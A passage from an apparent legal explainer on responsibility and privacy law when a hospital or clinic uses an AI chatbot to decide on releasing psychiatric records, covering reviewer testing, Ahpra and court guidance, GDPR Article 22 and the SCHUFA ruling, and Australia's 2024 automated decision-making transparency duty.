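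If a person will approve each answer, the organisation should test that person too. It can mix answers with known legal errors into the normal work, with controls to prevent the release of real records, and count how many the reviewers stop. Without this test, the organisation knows that a person checks every answer but not whether the checks catch errors.

### Who is responsible

Dr Netix or his employer remains responsible for the disclosure, whatever the chatbot advised. The NHMRC explains that the Privacy Act's obligations generally fall on the organisation, or on the practitioner if he is a sole trader. The guidelines also require a senior doctor with a significant role in the patient's care to take responsibility for the decision.

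Professional bodies take the same position. In its 2024 guidance on meeting professional obligations when using AI, Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, holds practitioners responsible for their care regardless of the technology and expects them to apply human judgment to anything an AI system produces. The Supreme Court of Victoria's 2024 guidelines for litigants similarly require lawyers who use generative AI to exercise professional skill and judgment in reviewing what goes to the court. These guidelines cover litigation, not records offices, but it would be odd to require a lawyer to check a chatbot's citations and not require a hospital to check a chatbot's answer before releasing a psychiatric file.

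Victoria's Health Complaints Commissioner can investigate complaints and order an organisation to fix a problem. According to Casley, the Commissioner can issue a compliance notice for a serious or flagrant breach, or when an organisation commits the same type of breach at least five times in two years, even if no single breach is serious. An office that relies on a chatbot could easily repeat a breach that often, because a model that gets an exception wrong once may make the same mistake for every patient.

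Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards.

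An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. A hospital whose clerks accept every recommendation from a model could face a similar argument, although the case did not concern health records.

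Australia's new duty of openness about automated decisions, created by the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, starts on 10 December 2026. It covers organisations under the Privacy Act, including private clinics but generally not Victorian public hospitals. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information, the program makes a decision or does something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

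The duty can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a private clinic's software reads Cassie's file and recommends telling Molly, the clinic would probably have to disclose that use. If Dr Netix asks a chatbot a general question that contains no personal information, the duty probably doesn't apply.

An organisation meets the duty through its privacy policy. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what the policy must include: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. In May, the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) sought comments on how to explain these requirements. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* reported that final guidance was due by September.

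The clinic's policy would have to describe its system in general terms, but the clinic would not have to tell Cassie that the software had made a recommendation about her. She could read the whole policy and still not know why Molly got a letter, which is another reason for Dr Netix to keep a proper record of his decision.
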